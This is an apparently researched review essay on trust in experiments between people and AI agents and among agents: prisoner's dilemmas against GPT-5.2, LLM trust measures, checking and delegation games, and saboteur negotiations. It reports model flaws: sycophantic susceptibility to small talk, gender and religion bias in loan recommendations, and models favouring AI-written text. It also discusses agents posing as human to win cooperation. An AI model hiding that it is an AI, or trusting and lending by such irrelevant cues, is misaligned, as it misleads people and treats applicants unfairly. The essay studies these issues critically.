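Bazazi and colleagues found a similar difference among 402 participants, whose partners were labeled by gender and as human or AI. Exploitation, meaning defection by players who expected their partner to cooperate, made up 29.5% of defections against humans and 40.6% of those against AI. As a share of all choices, exploitation was about 14% with humans and 21% with AI, while defection by players who expected their partner to defect was about 34% with humans and 30% with AI. The cooperation rate alone would not have revealed this difference, because it was almost the same with humans (52%) and AI (49%),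 a gap that chance could explain.

The gender label affected cooperation more than the AI label did. Participants cooperated with 58.6% of partners labelled female and 39.7% of those labelled male, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap between partners labelled human and those labelled AI was three points. Participants defected on "male" partners mostly because they expected those partners to defect. They most often exploited AI partners labelled female. The labels did not indicate how a particular partner would play, so expectations based on them were unwarranted whether or not they came true.

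*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people in some countries do not show a willingness to exploit AI. A fixed human attitude to machines is therefore unlikely to explain the willingness found elsewhere.

### Playing against GPT-5.2

Unlike the experiments above, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) let people talk freely, over many rounds, with an AI they knew to be an AI. Its 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory at Lancaster University. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points and mutual defection 17. If only one player defected, the defector got 37 points and the other player got none. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Participants received 8 pence for each point they earned in one randomly chosen game.

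Three groups played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and knew they were facing an AI chatbot. The first group could not chat with it, the second chatted for up to three minutes before each game, and the third chatted for up to two minutes before every round. The AI began each game with no memory of earlier ones. A fourth group played with other people and chatted before every round.

| | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
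|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 48.9% | 84.1% | 84.7% | 76.3% |
| Cooperation in the first round of each game | 57.7% | 91.5% | 88.9% | 82.8% |
| Cooperation in the last three games | 54.8% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 80.0% |

A single chat raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. With chat before every round, people cooperated slightly more with the AI than with another person, so there was no sign of a machine penalty (lower cooperation with machines than with people). The 8.4-point difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.051) and shrank to three points in the last three games.

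Anwar and Georgalos's experiment doesn't show whether chat removed a penalty for being an AI. It had no group of people playing each other without chat, so nobody knows whether the participants would have cooperated more with a silent person than with the silent AI.

Conclusions about trust in AI also depend heavily on which human pairs are used for comparison. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, included only the two groups that chatted with the AI (126 people) and compared them with human pairs from an experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler. By the last three games, those pairs cooperated 94% to 99% of the time, while people playing with the AI cooperated about 82% of the time. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperate with AI but do not trust it as they trust each other. They later added the no-chat group and their own human pairs. These pairs cooperated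 much less than Dvorak and Fehrler's, and the apparent lack of trust disappeared.

The new experiment's own human pairs are the fairer comparison because they played the same game. In Dvorak and Fehrler's version, players saw a signal of their partner's move that was wrong 10% of the time. Such noise should make cooperation harder, so it cannot explain why Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs cooperated more. With chat before every round, the two sets of human pairs differed by about 13 points, more than people and AI differed in the new experiment. The absence of a penalty for AI partners may therefore depend on who the human partners were.

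### Did people cooperate unconditionally?

Anwar and Georgalos compared each player's choices with six simple strategies to estimate what rules people were following. Without chat, "always defect" was the best fit for about 40% of players, and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects, was the best fit for another 40%. With one chat before each game, always defecting almost vanished and grim trigger rose to 56%. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against the AI was "always cooperate", at 40%. Against a person it was "tit-for-tat", which copies the partner's last move, also at 40%.

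Anwar and Georgalos interpret this as people reciprocating with humans but cooperating unconditionally with the AI. The evidence for this is thin, because the three cooperative strategies look identical until somebody defects, and only 16% of rounds in the group that chatted with the AI every round came after a defection. The shares of unconditional cooperators, 40% with the AI and 15% with people, were not clearly different (*p* = 0.06), although the shares playing tit-for-tat were clearly different. In the March version of the paper, the estimated share of unconditional cooperators with the AI was 12% when only the last three games were counted.

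The AI also gave people few reasons to stop cooperating. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten. In the group that chatted every round, the person defected first in 95% of the cases where cooperation broke down. We cannot learn from such games how people would respond to an AI that betrayed them.

### Why chat made such a difference

A player who cares only about points should start this game by cooperating if the partner is more than 27% likely to reciprocate. Against an AI that copies the player's last move, steady cooperation earns 150 points in a game of average length, which is five rounds. Steady defection earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, for a total of 105, and the difference is worth £3.60.

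The people who kept defecting against the silent AI won the first round but then lost more than they had gained, so they did not exploit it successfully. They may have distrusted the AI and expected it to defect, or they may have been trying to exploit it, thinking it would keep cooperating whatever they did. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask players what they expected, so we cannot tell which from their data.

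Chat gave participants the missing information about how the AI would play. The AI stated a recognisable rule in 98% of its pre-game messages and threatened to punish defection in 96%. A typical participant learned that the AI would cooperate but would retaliate if cheated, so their trust rested more on knowing that cheating would not benefit them than on a personal bond with the AI.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude more broadly that people keep promises to a machine but often bluff when they threaten it. By their count, players kept 94% to 98% of promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats. But these figures combine people's messages with the AI's, and the AI did most of the promising and threatening. Of the 441 conditional promises made before games, about 418 came from the AI. In the group that chatted every round, 64% of the AI's messages contained a threat, compared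 with 1.6% of people's. The figures therefore mainly describe GPT-5.2, which kept its promises but was often more lenient than it had threatened to be. People in that group stated a rule of their own only 26 times and followed it 22 times, too few cases to show much.

### Why the studies disagree

The conflict with the experiments on exploitation arises partly because cooperation is rewarded differently. A person who cooperates in a single-round game gives up points, but in a long game against an AI that retaliates, cooperating earns the most. Participants in the Lancaster experiment could therefore have reached 84 per cent cooperation without any regard for the AI, and they might have exploited it if they had met it only once.

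Repetition is not the whole explanation, because the 2019 experiment on disclosure also used a repeated game. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (*When Trust Collides*, 2025) had 30 participants play three games of 50 rounds each, and told them that one opponent was a person, one a rule-based program and one a language model. In fact, GPT-4 Turbo supplied the moves in all three games. The labels still affected most measures of cooperation. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a label may still affect how people treat a partner even after they have long experience of that partner's play.

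Chat looks more important. The evidence includes the 35-point rise in Lancaster and an experiment by Paweł Niszczota and colleagues (2025), cited by Anwar and Georgalos, in which communication increased cooperation with language models in a game played only once. The AI had no later round in which to retaliate, so communication must do more than announce a punishment. People may feel bound by what they have said, as they do after promises to other people, or they may become more confident that the AI will cooperate. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying chat and repetition independently, using both human and AI partners, and asking participants what they expect their partners to do.

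It may also matter who receives the AI's winnings. If nobody does, taking points from an AI deprives nobody of anything, and a moral person might do it without guilt. Ana's case differs because cheating the seller agent takes money from the bicycle's owner. But she may never meet the owner, and dealing through an agent could make the owner easy to forget. Anwar and Georgalos do not say whether anyone received the AI's points. Experimenters could test the effect by varying only whether the AI's points go to nobody, a company or a named person.

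### Trusting a counterparty that talks well

After one chat, 91.5% of people cooperated in the first round, before they had seen the AI make a move in that game. Most of them had not needed long experience to trust it this much. In the group that chatted before each game, cooperation already averaged 79% over the first three games, according to the March version.

People in the Lancaster experiment benefited from trusting GPT-5.2 because it usually did what it had said it would. Under the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, their trust was warranted only if they would have trusted an AI less when it was less likely to keep its word. The experiment cannot show this, because it had no AI that made the same promises and then defected. About a third of people's messages before games asked about the AI's strategy, and 15% concerned whether its word was reliable. Such questions help a player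 coordinate with an honest partner, but a dishonest partner can give the same answers.

There is some evidence that people discount an AI's words. In an experiment by Francesco Bogliacino and colleagues (2023, cited by Anwar and Georgalos), people believed an individual promise less when it was written by an AI than when it was written by a human. But AI-written messages contained more promises, and overall trust was about the same. McKee and colleagues (2024, reviewed by Yasseri and colleagues) found that how warm and competent an artificial agent seemed helped predict whether people would choose to play with it, even after accounting for its performance. An agent that seems warm may therefore attract more partners than its performance justifies.

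Repeated play limits the damage from an AI's betrayal, since a grim-trigger player loses one round and then stops cooperating. Chat before every round weakens this protection because the AI can explain itself after each defection. People in the group that had this chat let 67.9% of defections go unpunished. Most of those defections were probably responses to something the person had done, which are easier to forgive than a betrayal.

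Ana is buying only one bicycle, so she has no later rounds. Her conversation with the seller agent encourages her to trust it, and if its friendly promises are false, she will stop trusting it only after she has bought the bicycle.

### Exploiting an agent that trusts people

An agent that opens with cooperation risks that the person will defect. Cooperation with the silent AI broke down in 64.3% of games, and the person defected first in 99.6% of those. Opening with cooperation was still sensible for the AI, at least if its goal was to earn points. The 27% threshold applies to the AI too, and 57.7% of people, well above that threshold, opened cooperatively even without chat.

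Retaliation protected GPT-5.2. Without chat, it retaliated against almost every defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds. With chat before every round, players carried out only half of their threats to punish, and nearly all of the threats came from the AI. Suppose, as a simplification, that an AI has a 50% chance of retaliating against each defection. A person who defects in every round would then earn 37 points in the first round and an average of 27 in each later round, for a total of 145 in a game of average length, compared with 150 for steady cooperation. If the AI left more than about 56% of defections unpunished, constant defection would earn more than cooperation.

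The real AI probably forgave less arbitrarily than a coin toss would, and its decision may have depended on what the person said next. Forgiving on that basis helps with people who defected by mistake or on impulse, but does little against someone willing to type a false apology. A selling agent that kept accepting apologies from a buyer who kept cancelling would cost its principal money, even if the relationship seemed to improve.

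The harm may also spread beyond the agent and its principal. Harrell and Traeger (2025, cited in Anwar and Georgalos) found evidence that the way people and bots treat each other in a game carries over into how people then treat other people.

### What disclosure costs

The bots in the 2019 experiment drew more cooperation when people took them for human, which seems to be a reason not to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. *Human-Machine Interactions*, a press release on the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suggests that automated help desks might assist people faster if they could pass as human, and says that society will have to decide where transparency matters more than efficiency.

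But if an agent gets a person to cooperate by posing as a human, the person's trust is misplaced even when the outcome is good, because they are mistaken about what they are trusting. A rule that let agents hide that they are AIs would also apply to agents whose makers intend to cheat. And Ana needs to know that she is dealing with an AI to judge how much its sales record is worth.

The Lancaster result suggests that the trade-off between honesty and cooperation is less stark than supposed. Participants knew from the start that their partner was an AI, yet when chat was available they cooperated as much as people did with each other. Because no group believed that the AI was human, the experiment doesn't measure any loss of cooperation caused by disclosure. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that being open about an agent's strategy, and sticking to it, may matter more than giving the agent rich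 conversational abilities.

With only the label "You are talking to an AI", a user can't know whom the agent works for or what it will do if she breaks her word. An unscrupulous buyer who sees the label may also feel less guilty about cheating the agent. Penalties can deter him. According to Yasseri and colleagues, experiments by Makovi and colleagues (2025) showed that rewards and punishments can reduce people's bias against partners they assume to be machines.

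## How AI agents decide whom to trust

GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of nearly every game in Lancaster, but it might have done so with any partner. To tell whether such an agent trusts its partner, researchers can vary what it knows about the partner, but they also have to decide which behaviour to look at.

### Asking, sending and checking

The simplest way to measure how much a model trusts a partner is to ask it, usually with a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. Another is to make the model the sender in a trust game and record how much money it passes to its partner. Researchers can also charge the model for checking a partner's work and count how often it skips the check. An agent that acts on an answer it could have checked for one coin is relying on its partner to be right.

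None of these measures isolates trust. A model has nothing at stake when it answers a questionnaire, and language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to (sycophancy). A large transfer in a trust game may reflect generosity, an instruction, or descriptions of the game in the model's training data. An agent that skips checks may trust its partner, but it may also be saving coins or not considering the possibility of errors.

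Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, examined how well such measures agree, using persuasion rather than checking as their least direct measure. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other and tried to make one copy trust the other. In some versions the copies made small talk for three turns each. In others, the researchers inserted a friendly conversation they had written themselves, or told the trustor in its standing instructions that the two had a history together. They then gave the trustor:

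- an 18-question scale that psychologists use to assess trust between partners in close relationships;
- 36 versions of the trust game, with budgets of up to $100,000;
- an argument against its own answer to a contested question, to see whether it would change the answer.

For each question, a model received exactly the same argument in every version, so if small talk made it more likely to change its answer, a better argument was not the reason.

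The measures of trust often gave conflicting results. The researchers' interventions barely changed DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers and made it invest less at high stakes, but small talk made it especially easy to persuade. GPT-4o expressed much more trust in its partner after small talk but invested hardly any more. Combining small talk with instructions about a shared history did the most for persuasion and the least for investment. Correlations between the different kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative.

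Trust that is specific to a task should produce some disagreement of this sort. A person may believe a colleague about tax law and still refuse to lend him money. But one question in the experiment was whether the moon has an atmosphere, and three turns of small talk are no evidence about that, so the additional persuasion was unwarranted. The results also show that a model can become easier to mislead without reporting more trust. All three models are now old. The correlations compare only about two dozen ways of building trust, so they don't show whether models that report more trust than others are also easier to persuade.

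### Paying to check a teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by the checks that agents forgo. In Chen's game, four agents, A to D, escape from a room if one of them gives the right password. The password has four parts, each the answer to an arithmetic puzzle that only one agent holds. The others can see who has endorsed an answer to a puzzle, but not the answer itself. In every round, each agent has three options:

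- It can pass.
- It can pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently.
- It can volunteer a password. If the password is right, every surviving agent escapes. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins and agents that die score nothing, so checking less raises an agent's score as long as its teammates' answers are right.

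Agents A, B and C ran on the model under test. D followed a script that set in advance which games it would answer wrongly. Nobody told the other agents when D was wrong. They could suspect an error only when an agent checked D's puzzle and got a different answer, or when a volunteer died.

A model might check rarely because it trusts D or because it rarely checks anything. Chen therefore also ran each model without memory of earlier games, so that D was always a stranger. The difference between the two versions shows how much the shared history affected checking. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

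| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | Change | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

With a partner that was always right, four of the six models checked about 60% to 85% less than they did without memory. GPT-5.4 mini already checked little and cut back less. Chen calls this drop significant in the main text but not in the statistical appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the six, still checked nearly six times a game.

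GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly gave up checks on other copies of themselves, not on D. Without memory, only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks and 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's went to D's puzzle, because the models usually started with the first two puzzles and D held the fourth. The drop in checking therefore looks more like trust in a team that keeps escaping than trust in D as an individual.

D's record affected how often most of the models checked, which it should not have done if they had simply learned that checks waste coins. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 checked almost three times as often as with a faultless D. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked more than four times as often, returning to its level without memory. Sonnet 4.6 was an exception. One early failure did not change how often it checked, and it checked more, 2.87 times a game, only when D was right for three games and then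 wrong for two. The same sequence raised Opus 4.6 from 1.33 checks a game to 2.51, still only about half as many as it made with a stranger.

The models also differed in whom they checked after a failure. GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D after the early failure, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models kept giving D about a quarter of their checks, which is an even share because one puzzle in four was D's. Singling out D takes fewer checks if D is the problem, but spreading the checks makes sense when it is unclear to the agent who caused the failure.

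Agents regained trust in D more slowly than they had formed it. Within a few games, they checked a partner with a clean record less often. If the partner had failed at the start, they reduced their checks gradually, and most models never did so fully within the eleven games.

Chen then compared partners that had failed equally often but at different times. One version of D failed in games 1 and 2, another in games 1 and 5. Sonnet 4.6 made about 2.1 checks a game in both cases, but it aimed 57% of them at D after the consecutive failures and only 24% after the scattered ones. For Opus 4.6 the figures were 53% and 37%. Counting failures explains at most part of this difference. Under the Beta rule, D's estimated reliability would be lower at first if its failures were consecutive (25% instead of 50% before the third game, and 50% instead of 67% before the fifth), but the two estimates would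 be equal from the sixth game on. The Claude models still aimed more of their checks at D in later games if its failures had been consecutive. Chen suggests this happens because agents carry a running summary from game to game, in which they judge a partner unreliable after two consecutive failures but not after two isolated ones. Agents may also have overlooked more of the isolated failures, since nobody announced them.

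The timing of a cluster of failures also matters. Opus 4.6 was less suspicious of D at the end when D failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, than when D failed in the first two games, aiming 39% of its checks at D instead of 55%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious after the later failures. Chen ran only ten series for each pattern of failures and five with a reliable D, and treats differences between models as descriptive.

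Gemini 2.5 Flash's caution reduced its agents' survival. In the series with failures, it volunteered about half as often as GPT-5.1, and its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Of the deaths among Gemini's agents, 99% happened because nobody had volunteered. Chen takes this as a warning against requiring agents to check one another as much as possible.

The payoffs favour that conclusion, though. Indecision was the main cause of death for every model, including GPT-5.1 at 68%, because each round of waiting could kill somebody. The puzzles also involved only one- and two-digit arithmetic, so checks had little to find apart from D's scripted errors. Flash's caution might do well where mistakes are common and waiting does little harm. A model did not need to build up trust to score well here. With a reliable D, GPT-5.4 mini earned 3.44 coins per game, more than either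 Claude model, because it had never checked much.

### Judging people from a description

Agents in Chen's game could learn from experience, but an agent that screens loan applications usually has only a description of someone it has never dealt with. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, studied this case with five models from OpenAI and Google. In five scenarios, each model read about a person and made a decision, such as how much to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's age, gender and religion, as well as their competence, benevolence and integrity, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identified as the three grounds for trust. Lerman and Dover ran 43,200 simulations and gave the same scenarios to 1,000 people.

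Models and people both generally trusted those who were described favourably, but the descriptions affected the models more. On average, the models rated a highly competent senior manager 3.58 points above an incompetent one, while the gap in people's ratings was 1.57. People also tended to see someone they thought competent as kinder and more honest, whereas the models judged these three qualities more separately. In the donation scenario, the descriptions explained almost none of the variation in how much people gave.

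Lerman and Dover acknowledge that the models' consistency is partly due to how they were compared with people. Each model was run many times, and repeated runs of one model naturally vary less than answers from many different people.

When a model lends more to applicants described as "competent", whether its trust is warranted depends on who wrote the descriptions. If an auditor wrote them, the model is responding to evidence, but if the applicants wrote their own, it is lending more to those who praise themselves.

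Some of the differences had no such justification. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman when the other traits were equal. Jewish applicants received between $2,000 and $14,000 more, depending on the model, and older people generally did better in both the loan and the donation scenario. Humans showed weaker and less consistent effects. In the scenario about senior managers, gender, age and religion made little difference to the models, so an audit that used only that scenario would have missed these biases.

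### Human labels and AI prose

An agent may also know whether a stranger is a person or a machine. Studies seem to conflict on whether models favour people or other AI systems.

When asked to rate trustworthiness, models favour people. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), every model rated a human as more trustworthy than an algorithm, by 5 to 31 points. Calling the algorithm an "expert" raised its rating, while calling it an "LLM agent" lowered it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) cites a similar result from Sun and colleagues, who found that both people and models trusted the same text more when it was labelled as written by a human instead of an AI.

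The effect of labelling an adviser as human depends on how the person is described. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions with conflicting advice from a person and another language model. When the prompt called the person an expert, models that changed their answer usually moved towards the person's. When it called the person a friend, they were more inclined to side with the other model. The odds of moving towards the person were about 14 times higher for an expert than for a friend. Models changed their answers in only about 7% of cases with an expert and 4% with a friend.

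Deferring to an objection from a human expert is reasonable if it really comes from one and the expert knows the subject, but an agent that reads "a human expert disagrees" usually cannot verify either condition. Researchers have to count the errors that deference introduces as well as those it corrects to find out whether it helps. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tests this by keeping the evidence and the objection the same and changing only who is said to have raised it.

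When models choose between unlabelled texts, the preference seems to reverse. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products, research papers and films based on two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models mostly favoured what another model had described, and the researchers warned that AI agents making economic decisions could discriminate against people in general.

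Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the published version of that experiment. Five models wrote descriptions, and the same five chose between these and human ones, in both orders. For products, they picked GPT-4's text 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges picked it 36% of the time. A model was no more likely to favour its own text than text by the other four. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, which chance could explain, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. The models therefore seem to share a taste in prose rather than recognise and reward their own. Order also strongly affected their choices. In the runs that recorded it, models typically picked the same position in both orders for 40% of items, regardless of which text was there.

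The two sets of findings are compatible because the label studies vary what a model is told about the author, while the description study varies the text itself. A model could prefer AI prose when it isn't told that an AI wrote it, and a text that an AI wrote and a person signed might benefit from both tendencies. Neither the label nor the style shows whether the text is accurate. A model's choice of product may also reflect how clear or complete the description is, not only trust. The models in the Laurito experiment, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ in current agents.

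### What a check is worth

Even an agent with an accurate estimate of its partner's reliability can make poor use of it. For a single deal, comparing the estimate with a threshold is enough. If more deals will follow, the agent also has to consider what each choice will teach it. Chu and Huang tested this with 324 invented scenarios, in each of which a model makes three successive decisions about relying on, checking or helping an imperfect partner. The instructions state all the probabilities and costs, so the best choice follows from a calculation:

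*Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*) = E[*c*ₜ | *h*, *a*] + Σₒ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × *V*ₜ₊₁(*h*, *a*, *o*)

*V*ₜ(*h*) = the lowest *Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*) among the available actions, with *V*₄ = 0

- *h* is everything the agent knows at stage *t*: the rules, its past actions and what it has observed.
- *a* is the action it is considering.
- E[*c*ₜ | *h*, *a*] is the cost it should expect at this stage, including both fees and losses from failures.
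- *o* is something the agent might observe next, such as a success or a failure, and P(*o* | *h*, *a*) is the probability of observing it.
- *V*ₜ₊₁ is the expected cost of all later stages if the agent chooses as well as possible from then on.
- *V*₄ is zero because the scenario ends after the third decision.

*Q* is the total expected cost of an action, now and later, so the best action has the lowest *Q*. The last decision has nothing after it, so the calculation starts there and works backwards.

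In one scenario, an agent has to complete a small job in domain X, a job in domain Y and then a large job in X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that never fails. A failure costs 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. In each domain there is a 70% chance that the partner is good. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. After the first job, there is a 40% chance of a software change that leaves the partner equally likely to be good or weak in X, regardless of what it was before.

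Suppose the agent delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The probability that the partner is good in X rises from 0.7 to 0.875. The possible software change then reduces it to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725, so the partner has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job. Delegating that job has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, less than the 3.5 for a backup. If the partner had failed the first job, delegating the last would cost 5.88 on average, so the agent should buy the backup. The backup is also cheaper if the agent used one for the first job, because it would have learned nothing about the partner and delegating the last job would cost 3.94 on average.

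Delegating the first job is therefore better. Its expected cost is 1.12, compared with 1.8 for the backup, and learning its result reduces the expected cost of the last job from 3.50 to 3.27. The job in Y costs 2.24 either way, so the total expected cost is 6.63 if the agent delegates the first job and 7.54 if it does not. The result of the Y job should not affect the last decision, because the partner's quality in Y is independent of its quality in X.

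Seven models attempted all 324 scenarios. Testing before the work began was worth the cost in some scenarios but not in others. The last column covers 15 scenarios in which the agent had to accept a slightly higher cost at first to learn something useful.

| Model | All three decisions right | Unneeded tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Accepted a cost to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
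| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

The first column partly reflects formatting, because an answer that the scoring program could not read ended the scenario and counted as an error. This mainly affected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B.

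Most models bought too many tests. They bought 108 that were not worth the price, and 61 of these could not have reduced later costs. An informative test has no value if no result would change the decision. Suppose the bicycle shop cannot inspect frames and buys any frame it thinks is at least 80% likely to be sound. It thinks one seller's frame is 90% likely to be sound. A reference from another buyer would raise this to 93% or lower it to 84%, but the shop would buy in either case, so it should pay nothing for the reference.

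Other tests had some value, but less than their fees. In a scenario about an archive team, the agent could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. Without the test, the expected total cost was 10.009. The test would have lowered this by 0.046, less than a sixth of the fee, so buying it raised the expected total to 10.262. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

Sonnet 5 bought 29 of the 32 unneeded tests, but it rarely accepted an extra cost to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, it could follow one adviser's shipping route or reserve two advisers' routes. Reserving both cost less at the first stage (1.837 compared with 1.860) but would reveal only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser would show whether that adviser was reliable, which lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 reserved both, which saved 0.023 at the first stage but raised the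 expected total cost by 0.60.

Chu and Huang matched seven of the 15 scenarios with versions in which the agent could buy the same kind of information through an explicit audit. Sonnet 5 made the right first choice in all seven audit versions and in none of the originals. It evidently bought information when an option was labelled as a check, but did not account for the information it would also get by delegating work. Counting an agent's checks, as Chen did, would miss learning that happens through delegation.

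These problems are small and artificial, and each model attempted each scenario once. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that at least one language model can handle such decisions when given the facts. Judging an unfamiliar partner is harder, because real agents also have to estimate the probabilities that Chu and Huang supplied.

### Recognising an adversary without getting a deal

In Chu and Huang's scenarios the partner could fail, but it seldom had a reason to obstruct. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) used the TASMAN framework to study negotiations with a saboteur. In each group of five agents, one secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The group negotiated a series of 20 projects, each with five issues and four options per issue, for 1,024 possible deals. Each agent had private preferences and a minimum score below which it did better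 without a deal. The agents had up to 15 rounds to find a proposal that at least four of them accepted. Every project had at least seven deals that all four honest agents could accept.

After each negotiation, the agents rated their trust in each of the others from 0 to 1, and they carried only these scores forward. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores: a version of the Beta rule, a fixed set of behavioural measures, and the model's own judgement. Some agents received only the scores, while others also received guidance on how to use them when proposing and voting. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, because the other models either reached agreement almost every time without trust scores or often accepted deals below their own minimum.

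The honest agents soon worked out who the saboteur was, and by the fifth negotiation in the main setting they gave it their lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and method. The table shows how often the agents reached agreement, with ranges covering the three ways of scoring trust. A hard bargainer is an honest agent that holds out for more than its minimum.

| | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
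|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |

Trust scores alone did not significantly increase how often Gemini or Grok agents reached agreement. Many negotiations failed narrowly because one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected an honest agent's proposal that was good enough for every honest agent. When there were two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's.

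These rejections were so damaging because a proposal can survive only one. If the saboteur always rejects, all four honest agents have to accept for a proposal to pass. A hard bargainer that knows this should realise that its own vote is decisive, but the agents whose rejection blocked a deal noticed this in only 0.8% of cases. Some reasoned instead that the saboteur's opposition had already defeated the proposal.

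It can be sensible for an agent to hold out for a better deal. Suppose it gets 67 points without a deal and 77 from the current proposal, and hopes for a later one worth 92. Rejecting the proposal raises its expected score if the chance of getting the better deal is above 40%, since 0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 67 = 77. With a saboteur in the group, the better deal needs the votes of all the other honest agents, so the chance is lower than it would be among five honest agents. An agent that identifies the saboteur but doesn't lower its estimate of that chance will reject too many proposals.

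Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok when it used its own judgement, but it gained less from trust scores overall. When a Gemini agent's rejection was decisive, the agent had usually ignored the trust scores or set them aside. Two models are a small basis for general conclusions, and each group contained only one saboteur. Newer models may also follow the voting arithmetic better.

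### Failures of belief and failures of action

An agent can rely on the wrong party because its estimate is wrong or because it acts badly on a correct one. Suppose a bicycle shop's buying agent should inspect a frame when the chance that it is sound is below 95%. If the true chance is 90% but a friendly conversation raises the agent's estimate to 96%, it will skip the inspection and lose the shop $2 per bicycle on average, even though it applies the rule correctly. Better evidence would help this agent. It would not help an agent that correctly estimates 98% for another frame but inspects it anyway, which loses $1.20.

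To tell these failures apart, researchers can keep an agent's beliefs fixed and change how it uses them. Sarker and colleagues did this with Grok by giving guided agents the trust scores that unguided agents had formed. In the setting with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by an average of 25 percentage points, nearly as much as when the guided agents formed their own scores. Most of the problem in that setting was therefore how agents acted on their trust scores. With two hard bargainers, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

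But guidance could not replace accurate beliefs. Giving guided agents random trust scores did not significantly change agreement, and setting every score to 0.5 lowered it by about five points in three of the four comparisons.

Chu and Huang took the opposite approach in 24 scenarios, telling the models the exact probability of each of the partner's hidden states. If the models' errors came only from faulty estimates, this should have removed them. Among 396 pairs of valid decisions with the same history, giving the probabilities corrected 18 wrong decisions and made 10 correct ones wrong. GPT-6 Luna corrected four errors and made three new ones, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six and made five. Some of the original errors may well have come from faulty estimates, but accurate probabilities did not reliably produce good decisions. Chu and Huang did not run the same scenarios twice without the probabilities,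 so some of the changes in both directions may be random.

The unneeded tests also look mostly like failures of action, since the instructions contained enough information to show that a result could not affect the models' next step. Excessive caution after a failure is harder to classify. In one scenario, a standard contract was best after a partner had succeeded, and a more expensive contract with performance incentives was best after the partner had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 chose the incentive contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure, but they may have underestimated the partner both times or preferred to pay for protection.

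When small talk, gender or religion affects a model's trust in someone, the fault is more likely to be in what the model believes than in how it acts on that belief. These factors seem to change how reliable the model thinks the person is, though they aren't evidence of reliability. A better decision rule would still use the mistaken estimate, so removing an applicant's religion from the file would help more.

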